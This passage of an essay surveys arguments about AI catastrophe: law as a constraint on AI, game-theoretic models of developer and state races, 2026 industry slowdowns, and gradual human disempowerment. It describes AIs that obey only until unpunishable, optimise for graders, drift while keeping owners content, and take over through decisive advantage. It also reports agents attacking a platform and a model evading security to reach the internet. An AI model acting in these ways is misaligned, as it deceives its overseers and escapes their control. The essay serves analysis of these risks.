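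The programmer may have good reason to think she has given her AI the right values, but other people must take her word for it. The blogger therefore thought values would matter most if the first powerful AI left only its programmer with any influence, and that rules would matter more if the rest of humanity still had a say.

This is a good reason to want rules that outsiders can enforce, but an AI's record of keeping those rules cannot show whether it will still keep them once it is too strong to punish. Suppose one AI respects the law and another obeys it only until that point. Both will have clean records while courts can still punish them. If a clean record is equally likely from either, seeing one should not change anyone's estimate of which kind of AI they are dealing with. Checking compliance still keeps people safe for as long as someone can enforce the rules, and it can catch an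 AI that breaks them too early.

### Law as a model for AI behaviour

Hanson imagines AIs as legal parties with property and interests of their own. More recently, Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, proposes using law to shape how AIs behave. He argues that lawyers have worked for centuries on problems closely related to alignment. Earlier commentators mostly treated law as a way to penalise an AI for bad conduct. Boeglin wants developers to use it also as a source of worked solutions that an AI can learn from.

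In his main example, a user tells an AI assistant to book a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for a particular night. A motor race that day has pushed the price to 1,000 dollars, and an equally good hotel in nearby Indianapolis costs much less. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, implies that the assistant should serve the user rather than earn its developer a higher commission. It should interpret the instruction in light of what it knows about the user's purpose, and ask if the meaning is unclear. Under criminal law, it also must not blackmail the hotelier for a discount, even if the user wouldn't mind.

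Boeglin gives several reasons for starting with law. Developers already want to avoid liability, and courts have tested legal rules against a huge variety of real disputes. Statutes and decided cases also provide far more training material than any ethical theory, and lawyers agree more often about what is legal than other people do about what is right. In democracies, law also has a better claim to legitimacy because it comes from a public process for settling disagreements about values. This would partly answer whose values an AI should follow, though Boeglin worries that some countries' laws would teach an AI to discriminate.

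He accepts that law is incomplete, since it forbids some acts but often doesn't settle which permitted act to choose. He would find this objection quite forceful if AIs regularly acted for themselves, but he assumes that almost all AIs will act as agents of some person or company for the foreseeable future. The proposal therefore best suits AIs that take instructions from people, whereas the argument for catastrophe concerns AIs that no longer do.

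An AI could also know the law without wanting to follow it. In a discussion of *Learning Societal Values from Law as Part of an AGI*, a reader objected that any artificial general intelligence (an AI with broadly human-level abilities) would very likely understand democratic laws anyway, so teaching it law would make a catastrophe only slightly less likely. Boeglin's proposal goes further, because he wants training to reward lawful conduct and not just legal knowledge. But the AI might still learn only to satisfy whoever grades it.

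The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor trust ordinary institutions for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations adapt slowly to new technology. They would rather make society more resilient than concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Hanson expects an economy in which AIs far surpass people, so his argument depends on the law surviving a much larger shift in power than Narayanan and Kapoor foresee.

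### Whether obeying the law is itself a value

In his 2012 reply to Hanson, Chalmers raised two problems that arise because superhuman AIs would be far more powerful than humans. Humans may be unable to offer the AIs as much as they could gain by breaking with us. The AIs may also have little incentive to obey our laws, as he had already warned in his footnote. How serious these problems are depends on what the AIs want. If their motives are enough like ours, we may have something they value, and they may have reasons to keep the law stable. Chalmers thought even this was far from clear, given how invading societies have treated indigenous ones.

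A simple model shows where he and Hanson part. Suppose that an AI would gain *G* by breaking the law. With probability *p* it would suffer a loss *L*, which includes any damage to the legal order it relies on. Let *w* be the weight it gives to obeying the law for its own sake. The AI obeys if

*G* < *pL* + *w*.

Hanson's case rests mainly on *pL*. If *G* is 10 and *L* is 200, an AI that cares nothing for law will still obey as long as *p*, the chance of the loss, is above 5%. It can want paperclips, scientific discoveries or anything else that doesn't raise *G* too far. But *p* falls as the AI becomes stronger than the courts and everyone who might support them. If *p* falls to zero, the AI will obey only if *w* is greater than 10, and *w* measures a value that developers would have to instil by the same uncertain methods as any other.

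One reader of Hanson's 2009 post had already asked why builders who could make robots value obedience would not also give them other good values, such as non-violence. Hanson's side can answer that instilling respect for law is a narrower task than instilling everything people care about. People who disagree about religion can still agree that theft is wrong and that contracts bind. An AI with a strong enough respect for law could have very strange goals in other respects and still leave people their property. This answer requires far less than full agreement on values, but anyone who gives it has to accept Chalmers's point that an AI's motives must lie within some acceptable range.

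The smaller target is still hard to define. An AI that aims only to comply with whatever law is in force could spend its wealth on changing the law and then seize people's land legally. To prevent this, it would also have to respect the lawmaking process and people's place in it. Unclear cases are also difficult. Boeglin cites a procedure from the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, under which an AI refuses any clearly illegal act. If an act may be illegal, the AI consults a legal adviser about the likely consequences and weighs them against the benefit to the person it serves. The refusal works like a very large *w*, but the weighing depends on *pL*, so an AI that faced little threat from the courts would resolve most doubts in its own side's favour.

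### One dominant AI or many

*pL* stays high only if someone can still impose the loss. Other AIs might do so, since they also depend on the law, but they could not if a single AI gained a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to overrule everyone else combined. Hanson's argument therefore requires power to stay spread out.

In writing on AI, "foom" means the sudden rise of one system from obscurity to dominance. Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008, and *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* introduces a later debate with Hanson as a sequel. Hanson thought foom much less likely than Yudkowsky did, but he wrote in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that, as far as he could tell, it was still the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk. In a 2019 interview, summarized in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that large efforts should wait, since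 people will know more about the problem later and could use the money for other things now.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which Hanson listed what a sudden takeover would require. One small company would have to find a single extremely powerful innovation and keep others from using it while it grew. Its AI would have to be an agent with its own plans and manage the enormous problems of coordinating its own parts. The AI's goals would have to diverge from its owners' without the owners noticing in time, despite the usual testing. Hanson also knew of no case in which one tiny part of the world had suddenly exterminated the rest.

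*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) disputes each requirement. It argues that a superintelligent AI could build a highly productive economy of its own, so it would not need to win in the existing one. Such an AI could also easily coordinate itself, and turning a powerful tool into an agent would take only a small change. As for the lack of precedent, the paper argues that people should reason about AI as they would about a huge nuclear bomb. To judge whether the bomb could cause human extinction, they would work out what it does rather than look at how long past economic transitions took.

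Part of this dispute is about how fast a leading AI would grow compared with how fast others could copy it. Suppose a company's resources equal a fraction *s* of the rest of the world's, and this fraction doubles every *D* months until rivals catch up with its methods after *T* months. The company overtakes the rest of the world only if *s* × 2^(*T*/*D*) is greater than one. The table assumes that *D* is one month and *T* is six.

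| Starting size compared with the rest of the world | Doublings needed to match the rest | Size when rivals catch up after six months |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | about 20 | 0.006% |
| One thousandth | about 10 | 6% |
| One hundredth | about 7 | 64% |

A tiny company that doubles every month is still tiny after six months. If it doubled every week, it would pass the rest of the world in about 20 weeks, before anyone had copied it. Hanson's doubts are therefore strongest for a small company whose ideas spread quickly, the case he describes. A developer that already controlled a hundredth of the world's resources would come close to matching everyone else even at the slower rate. The model also assumes that power grows in proportion to resources. An AI that designed a decisive weapon would need far fewer resources, and the critic expects superintelligence to have that kind of ability.

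Commenters on *Contra Hanson* debated whether a company would notice what it had built. One objected that the critic kept invoking the AI's superintelligence, which the AI would have only after it had grown, and which therefore could not explain why its owners had failed to notice and control it earlier. Another replied that the AI would not need to be very clever, because developers in 2023 had no good measure of a model's dangerous qualities and no automatic switch to stop its training. Even if a cautious company stopped, the commenter argued, its managers might decide to resume, or impatient staff might take the new design to a less careful rival.

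The last possibility partly supports Hanson's view. Staff who take a design to a rival make caution harder to maintain, but they also spread an innovation that one company would have to keep to itself for its AI to dominate. Leaks and imitation therefore make a single dominant AI less likely, but they make it more likely that several companies will have AIs that none of them can control.

People can fear AI without expecting foom. A reader of Hanson's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023) responded to its discussion of foom by saying that many of the scenarios behind a popular survey answer about AI risk involved a slow rise. In such a scenario, many AIs might grow strong together, with none able to overrule the others. As Hanson expects, they would need institutions to divide resources and keep the peace among themselves. But they could build those institutions without people, and people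 with little power might be unable to insist on a place in them.

Hanson's side replies that AIs will start out weak, so people will have time to learn how to control them and can use the friendlier ones to help restrain the rest. A company that loses control of its AI also loses money, which gives it a reason to be careful. Hanson compares AI companies with today's large organisations, which he considers effectively superintelligent already. He thinks competition keeps those organisations tolerable, and that humans as a whole will do fine even if some AI companies suffer the equivalent of a coup, as long as each company is only a small part of the economy.

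The critic replies that even the largest organisation is much less intelligent than the AIs he fears, so success in controlling organisations reveals little about whether people could control those AIs. Competition among AIs can stop any one of them from taking everything, but it protects people only if the AIs have a reason to include people in any peace they keep among themselves. Hanson's two priorities are meant to create that reason, and they would have to take effect while people still had enough power to shape the institutions.

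## Races between developers and between states

Hanson counts on competition to stop any one company or AI from becoming too powerful. Others see competition as the main source of danger. They think each developer would take more care if it could trust the others to do the same. A company that spends an extra six months testing its model may lose to one that doesn't, so each company tests less, and together they run risks that none of them wanted. States face the same problem, and no court can force them to keep their promises.

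### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave this argument a mathematical form. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds. Capability mostly decides who wins when *μ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when *μ* is small.

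Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, is how much worse a team considers a rival's safe victory than its own. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

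*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. If all the capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second team. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team would have to drop to *s* − Δ to overtake it. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader therefore can't raise its safety level above Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake it, so races are most dangerous when they are close and the teams are bitter rivals.

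The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. Extra teams increase it, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes the winner less likely to be weak. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

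Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance about capabilities is safest, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace. The results are compatible because the situations differ. Teams in the 2013 model make no agreements, so news of a close rival only gives the leader a reason to hurry. Firms that are trying to go slowly together each need to see that the other is doing so. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

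### When trust is enough

A smaller game shows the effect of enmity. Two teams each choose to be careful or fast. A fast team beats a careful one, and if both go at the same speed, a coin toss decides the winner. A careful winner never causes a disaster, but a fast winner causes one 30% of the time. The table gives the value of each outcome to the team choosing the row.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
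|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 − *e*/2 | 0.7(1 − *e*) |
| Fast | 0.7 | 0.7(1 − *e*/2) |

Suppose *e* is 0.8. Two careful teams each get 0.6, but either could get 0.7 by going fast. Once one does, the other does better to follow, since it would get 0.42 by going fast and only 0.14 by staying careful. Both then end up with 0.42 instead of 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be careful won't solve it, because each team gains by breaking the promise whatever the other does. The teams would need someone to enforce the deal, for instance with a fine worth more than 0.1.

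Now suppose that enmity, *e*, is 0.4. Two careful teams each get 0.8, and switching to fast would give only 0.7, so neither wants to switch. The danger is that a team may expect its rival to race, and then it does better to race too. A team should be careful if it is at least 58% sure that its rival will be. So when *e* is below 0.6, both teams will be careful if each trusts the other enough to be careful.

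The threshold also depends on how dangerous the teams think rushing is. If a fast winner causes disaster with probability *d*, racing against a careful rival is worthwhile only when enmity *e* is above 2*d*. Teams that put *d* at 5% will race if *e* is above 0.1, while those that put it at 50% have no reason to race against a careful rival even if *e* is 1.

The only values that affect the risk in this game are those the teams hold towards each other. With the same technology, two teams that trust each other and have an enmity of 0.4 run no risk of disaster, while two teams with an enmity of 0.8 run a 30% risk. The game does not model the AI's own values, though they could explain the 30% risk.

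Real people also respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's earlier choices into account, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game played by language models. A safe company advances one step each round and an unsafe one advances one and a half. After a hidden number of rounds, the leader takes the prize. Each unsafe choice increases the chance of a setback, but only for the company that made it. A real AI disaster would also hurt people outside the company, so a real developer would bear a smaller share of the harm from its own haste than these players did.

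### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the clearest case that year of competition overriding caution, because the new policy made the decision to pause depend on the company's position in the race.

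Although Anthropic would not promise restraint regardless of what its rivals did, it still gave up some of its lead at about the same time. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the Tech Trenches blog, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead.

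In July, employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which started a debate about slowing AI down so that alignment research could catch up. That month, OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company's platform during a test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training.

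Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the July attack had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Later that September, OpenAI paused training again after one of its models got round security measures and gained access to the internet. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed that decision to tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

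These decisions had competitive drawbacks, so they are evidence against the idea that competition always determines what developers do. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence. Customers have little use for a model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a public-spirited one. A pause in training is stronger evidence because it delays products that might have sold well.

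The small game may explain why the companies showed restraint when they did. They were still rivals in September, but the summer's incidents had given them reason to raise their estimates of the danger, *d*. With an enmity of 0.4, a team will race against a careful rival if it puts *d* at 10%, but not if it puts it at 30%. If this explanation is right, the companies' caution may last only as long as their estimates stay high.

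On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November until at least January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed principles for new laws. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait about 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). OpenAI asked the same day for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones, which means both companies were in effect asking for someone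 to enforce shared rules.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models ten days before its shares went on sale. The post accepts that the company probably did move something, since it had already disclosed a delay to investors in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

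Even a sincere delay does little to build trust if rivals can't check it. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises this commitment but says the companies have not fully kept it, partly to protect their intellectual property. Any such scheme has to reveal enough to reassure competitors without revealing anything they could use.

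Competition law may be another obstacle, because a court might treat rival companies that agreed to slow down together as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The same article reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which sells the equipment that new models require, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. Government could remove the legal obstacle by ordering the slowdown itself, but President Donald Trump promised in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*.

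### The race between states

States are probably more hostile to each other than companies in the same country are. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies, rather than authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. In his November essay, Amodei rejects a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

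People with money at stake have encouraged some of this enmity. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Trump the day after his inauguration that America had to win the "AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in an essay against safety regulation. Their financial interest is a reason not to treat *e* as fixed, though it doesn't show that they were wrong about what a Chinese victory would mean.

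In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe estimates how much danger rational leaders might accept. He compares the race to an auction in which even the losers pay their bids, except that the bids are risks. In the standard model with two bidders, each can expect to pay a third of what the prize is worth. If a leader thinks that winning would improve on the present as much as a nuclear war would worsen it, he should be willing to accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war.

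Dafoe expects real leaders to do worse. They may never have faced such a contest, and they may care about honour or simply about winning. He repeats an economists' joke that the quickest way to raise 100 dollars is to auction 10 dollars this way, because some bidders will keep going to avoid losing what they have already bid. Each side may also believe that its own AI work is safer than its rival's, conclude that the rival is reckless, and take more risks in response. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on the safety research that both need.

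Other authors deny that states are trapped in a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma but disputes the payoffs. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the dangers, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which self-interest alone can lead two countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. That agrees with the small game, where racing against a careful rival stops being the better choice once *d* is large enough. But the model treats the harm from a misaligned superintelligence as an objective quantity, whereas governments hold very different beliefs about it. According to the paper, such differences would probably affect whether a moratorium is rational.

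Another objection is that there may be no race to win. According to an article in Lawfare, AI competition has no finish line and rivals quickly copy one another's knowledge. If so, a state loses little by coming second and has less reason to hurry. This argument fits ordinary economic and military competition well, but less so if the first superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, because gaining that advantage would be a finish line.

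How much one country can achieve alone depends on its lead and on how much time safety requires. mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could slow down without China, given that no other country can produce a frontier model. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei supposes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

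The two governments took a much smaller step in September, when they agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. This may help each learn of the other's accidents and so form a similar view of the danger, but it doesn't limit how fast either develops AI.

### A cause behind the cause

Someone who thinks, as Chalmers does, that the danger lies in an AI's values can accept almost all of this. Armstrong and colleagues simply assume that skimping on precautions makes disaster more likely. The obvious explanation is that a hurried team is more likely to build an AI with the wrong values. On this view, competition is only an indirect cause of disaster, and a race to build AIs that were bound to care about everyone would be no more alarming than a race to cure a disease.

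The objection is partly right, but haste can kill people even when no machine has goals. Dafoe's examples of commercial races that led to excessive risk include Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner involved in two fatal crashes. Hurried developers may likewise fail to stop criminals from using an obedient AI to make a biological weapon, or thieves from copying the model, even if the AI's values are exactly what its makers intended.

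Even where misaligned AI is the danger, it may be better to act on the race that leads to it. If a driver crashes because he fell asleep, and he fell asleep because his employer makes him work 20 hours a day, it makes sense to change the working hours. One law that slowed every leading developer would give all of their alignment teams more time, and nobody would have to know in advance which technique would work.

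A slowdown helps only if researchers can use the extra time. Amodei thinks one would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40%. If each extra year of work halves it, two more years would bring it down to 10%. If halving it takes ten years, as someone closer to Lifland's view might expect, two more years would bring it down only to about 35%. So how much a slowdown helps depends on how hard alignment is, and people who worry about values disagree about that too. Slowing the race matters most if alignment is too hard for hurried teams but manageable for teams with more time.

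### Capitalism or rivalry

Many critics blame capitalism for the haste of AI development. Private companies now lead it, and their owners profit from more powerful systems while much of the risk falls on other people. A government has more reason to weigh that risk because its own citizens bear it, and it may also worry about mass unemployment or unrest. This is a good explanation of why companies have moved faster than most governments would have.

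States without capitalists have raced too. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons and competed in space, and its safety record, including the Chernobyl disaster, was no better than that of its capitalist rivals. China's government promotes AI for national power as well as growth. Nationalising every American AI company would end the rivalry between them and might allow more caution at home. But the race with China would continue, and it could get worse if officials were more hostile to China than the companies' owners had been.

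Competition can also reward safety when the people choosing care about it. Car makers advertise crash protection because buyers want it. Amodei relies on a similar effect, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. This can work even for dangers that customers ignore, if talented staff care about people outside the company. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence pushes others to race too, and that the company could still set an example from second place.

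## Competition when every AI obeys its owner

A race between developers ends once somebody builds a powerful AI, but the owners of such AIs keep competing. Suppose the technical work has succeeded and no AI pursues a goal its owner would reject. If people could still lose control of their future, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps rivalry between owners or what happens to a society that no longer needs most people's work.

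### A disaster with no single culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is to blame. ("Multipolar" means having many powerful parties rather than one.) In the main story, rival software companies sell tools that help managers make more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the tools can run their staff and even settle disputes. The tools soon replace managers in nearly every industry, and companies that keep people in charge fall behind.

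The most automated companies then form their own economy, which Critch calls the production web. They produce materials, buildings, electricity and, using robots, almost anything else, so they no longer need to buy from outside the group. One company adapts the management software to do engineering, including upgrades to the software itself. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all of the companies' workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

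For a while people do well, because the companies sell them goods at very low prices. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Competition law doesn't help, since it is based on harm to consumers, and these consumers are paying low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the factories too much to shut them down, and the factories are too well defended. The companies gradually use up or ruin the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

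Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too and governments demand regular reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Anyone who wanders off soon catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than to persuade one person. Similarly, he thinks correcting or closing one AI company would not be enough, and might be harder than easing the competition that all of them face.

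One reader objected that these stories assume a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient method. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. Both would give people more time, but neither would change the direction of events unless it lasted.

Steady growth could produce the first part of the story without anyone intending it. Suppose that companies with people in charge produce 90% of all output and grow 5% a year, while fully automated companies produce 10% and grow 10% a year. If total output starts at 100, the first group produces 1,032 after 50 years and the second produces 1,174. The first group's share of output falls from 90% to about 47% in that time, and to about 8% after a century.

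The companies with people in charge still produce more than eleven times as much as before, so the people in them aren't necessarily poorer. The example also doesn't specify who owns the automated companies. If those companies obey human shareholders, people still decide what happens to all of the output, even though machines direct more than half of the work. For this to lead to extinction, the owners would have to lose control of their companies.

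### Whether the machines in the story obey

Paul Christiano could not see how the owners would lose control. He argued that a company whose AI worked for its shareholders would automate just as thoroughly, join the same trading network and grow just as fast. It would give the shareholders the proceeds when they asked. If food and oxygen ran short, the company's AI would work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity for the factories. The AI would also tell the board what was happening, because the owners would want to know. Christiano concluded that the AIs in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

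The story partly supports him, because Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned early in the software boom to yield productive business practices. In reply, Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree. He suggested that at first a board meets its automated chief executive regularly to correct its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them. The AI may warn that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop, but they never reach an agreement, partly because competition law discourages one.

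Small errors add up only if nobody corrects them. If an AI makes the decision its board would want 99.99% of the time, the chance that it gets 10,000 decisions in a row right is about 37%. But an AI that wanted what its board wanted would help find and undo its own mistakes. Christiano considered it a central example of misalignment when an AI keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner wants. By that standard, the AIs in the story are no longer obedient by the end, although their owners let them drift because of competition.

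Critch agreed with the researcher Rohin Shah's suggestion that the story would stop being plausible if people fixed either the misalignment or the failure to coordinate. He had never claimed that alignment didn't matter, but he thought an additional researcher would do more good by working on how companies and countries could strike bargains, because technology companies already had strong reasons to make their systems do what the companies wanted.

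Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much looking after people would slow a company down. Christiano thought it would do so very little. He estimated that if the average owner saves 99% of her income and you save only 95%, your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third.) The table uses the earlier growth example, in which a group of companies that serves people starts with 90% of output. Its rivals start with 10% and grow 10% a year.

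| Yearly growth of the companies that serve people | Their share after 50 years | Their share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 8% |
| 9% | 85% | 78% |
| 9.9% | 90% | 89% |

If serving people halves a company's growth rate, competition will push such companies to the margins. If it lowers the rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, they will still dominate after a century. Paying dividends probably slows growth only slightly. Waiting for a human board to approve each decision could slow it a great deal, because machines might make thousands of deals before the board could meet. How much serving people slows growth therefore depends on whether an AI can be trusted to act for its owner without asking, which is largely a question about alignment.

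Critch also argued that the loss would not stay small. Two rival societies could both want to preserve human values, but if a business culture focused only on power and efficiency made one of them richer, the other would copy it. Companies with simple goals, such as producing more, may also cooperate more easily than societies with complicated goals. Christiano asked why the companies would cooperate at all. An American manufacturer that gave its best methods to Chinese competitors would lose money even if they shared its goals, and one that sold them would be doing what the United States wanted anyway. He also doubted that people who value power for its own sake would outcompete people who value human flourishing but invest just as patiently.

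### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence as AIs replace them in the economy, culture and the state, even without any seizure of power and with each AI doing its job as specified. The paper gives two reasons why these institutions serve people fairly well today. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions depend on human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without that dependence.

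A customer can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas benefit from supplying it, and she can pay for it because someone needs her work too. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, companies would have less reason to respond to people as workers or customers. This leaves open whether savings and property could make up for lost wages. The change could also reinforce itself, because people who expect a machine to take over a profession won't spend years training for it, which makes the machine more necessary.

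States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need less tax from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. An AI economy could have the same effect in many more countries. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that governments would inevitably listen less. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its citizens and relies on their work.

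If keeping the schools open costs a ruler 5 and educated workers will pay him an extra 8 in tax, he will keep them open even if he cares nothing for children. If machines do most of the work and education brings in only 1, he will close the schools unless he values the children themselves at more than 4. When rulers no longer depend on people's work, the values of whoever runs the institutions matter much more, which supports those who worry about values.

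Harmful ideas have been limited by their need for living people to spread them, so a belief that ruins the communities holding it usually disappears with them. AIs that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep such a belief going without those people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of the text on which companies trained later models. People then found it easy to bring out a similar character in other companies' systems. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

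Using one institution to make up for the failure of another can create new problems. If automation takes away wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, which would leave them more vulnerable if it stopped serving them. The AI companies would also have money to lobby against the tax. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions are not enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the decline.

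A more recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines this scenario together with one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller AI-related harms build up until some event brings about a collapse. It points out that such accounts assume, openly or not, that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and stable governments, so if the loss of human influence damaged these, progress might stall and give people a chance to recover. That would be more likely in Kasirzadeh's scenario than in the milder version of gradual disempowerment. In the milder version, the economy thrives and most people stay comfortable, so nothing obvious goes wrong until they try to change course and find that they can't.

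### Advice from an aligned AI

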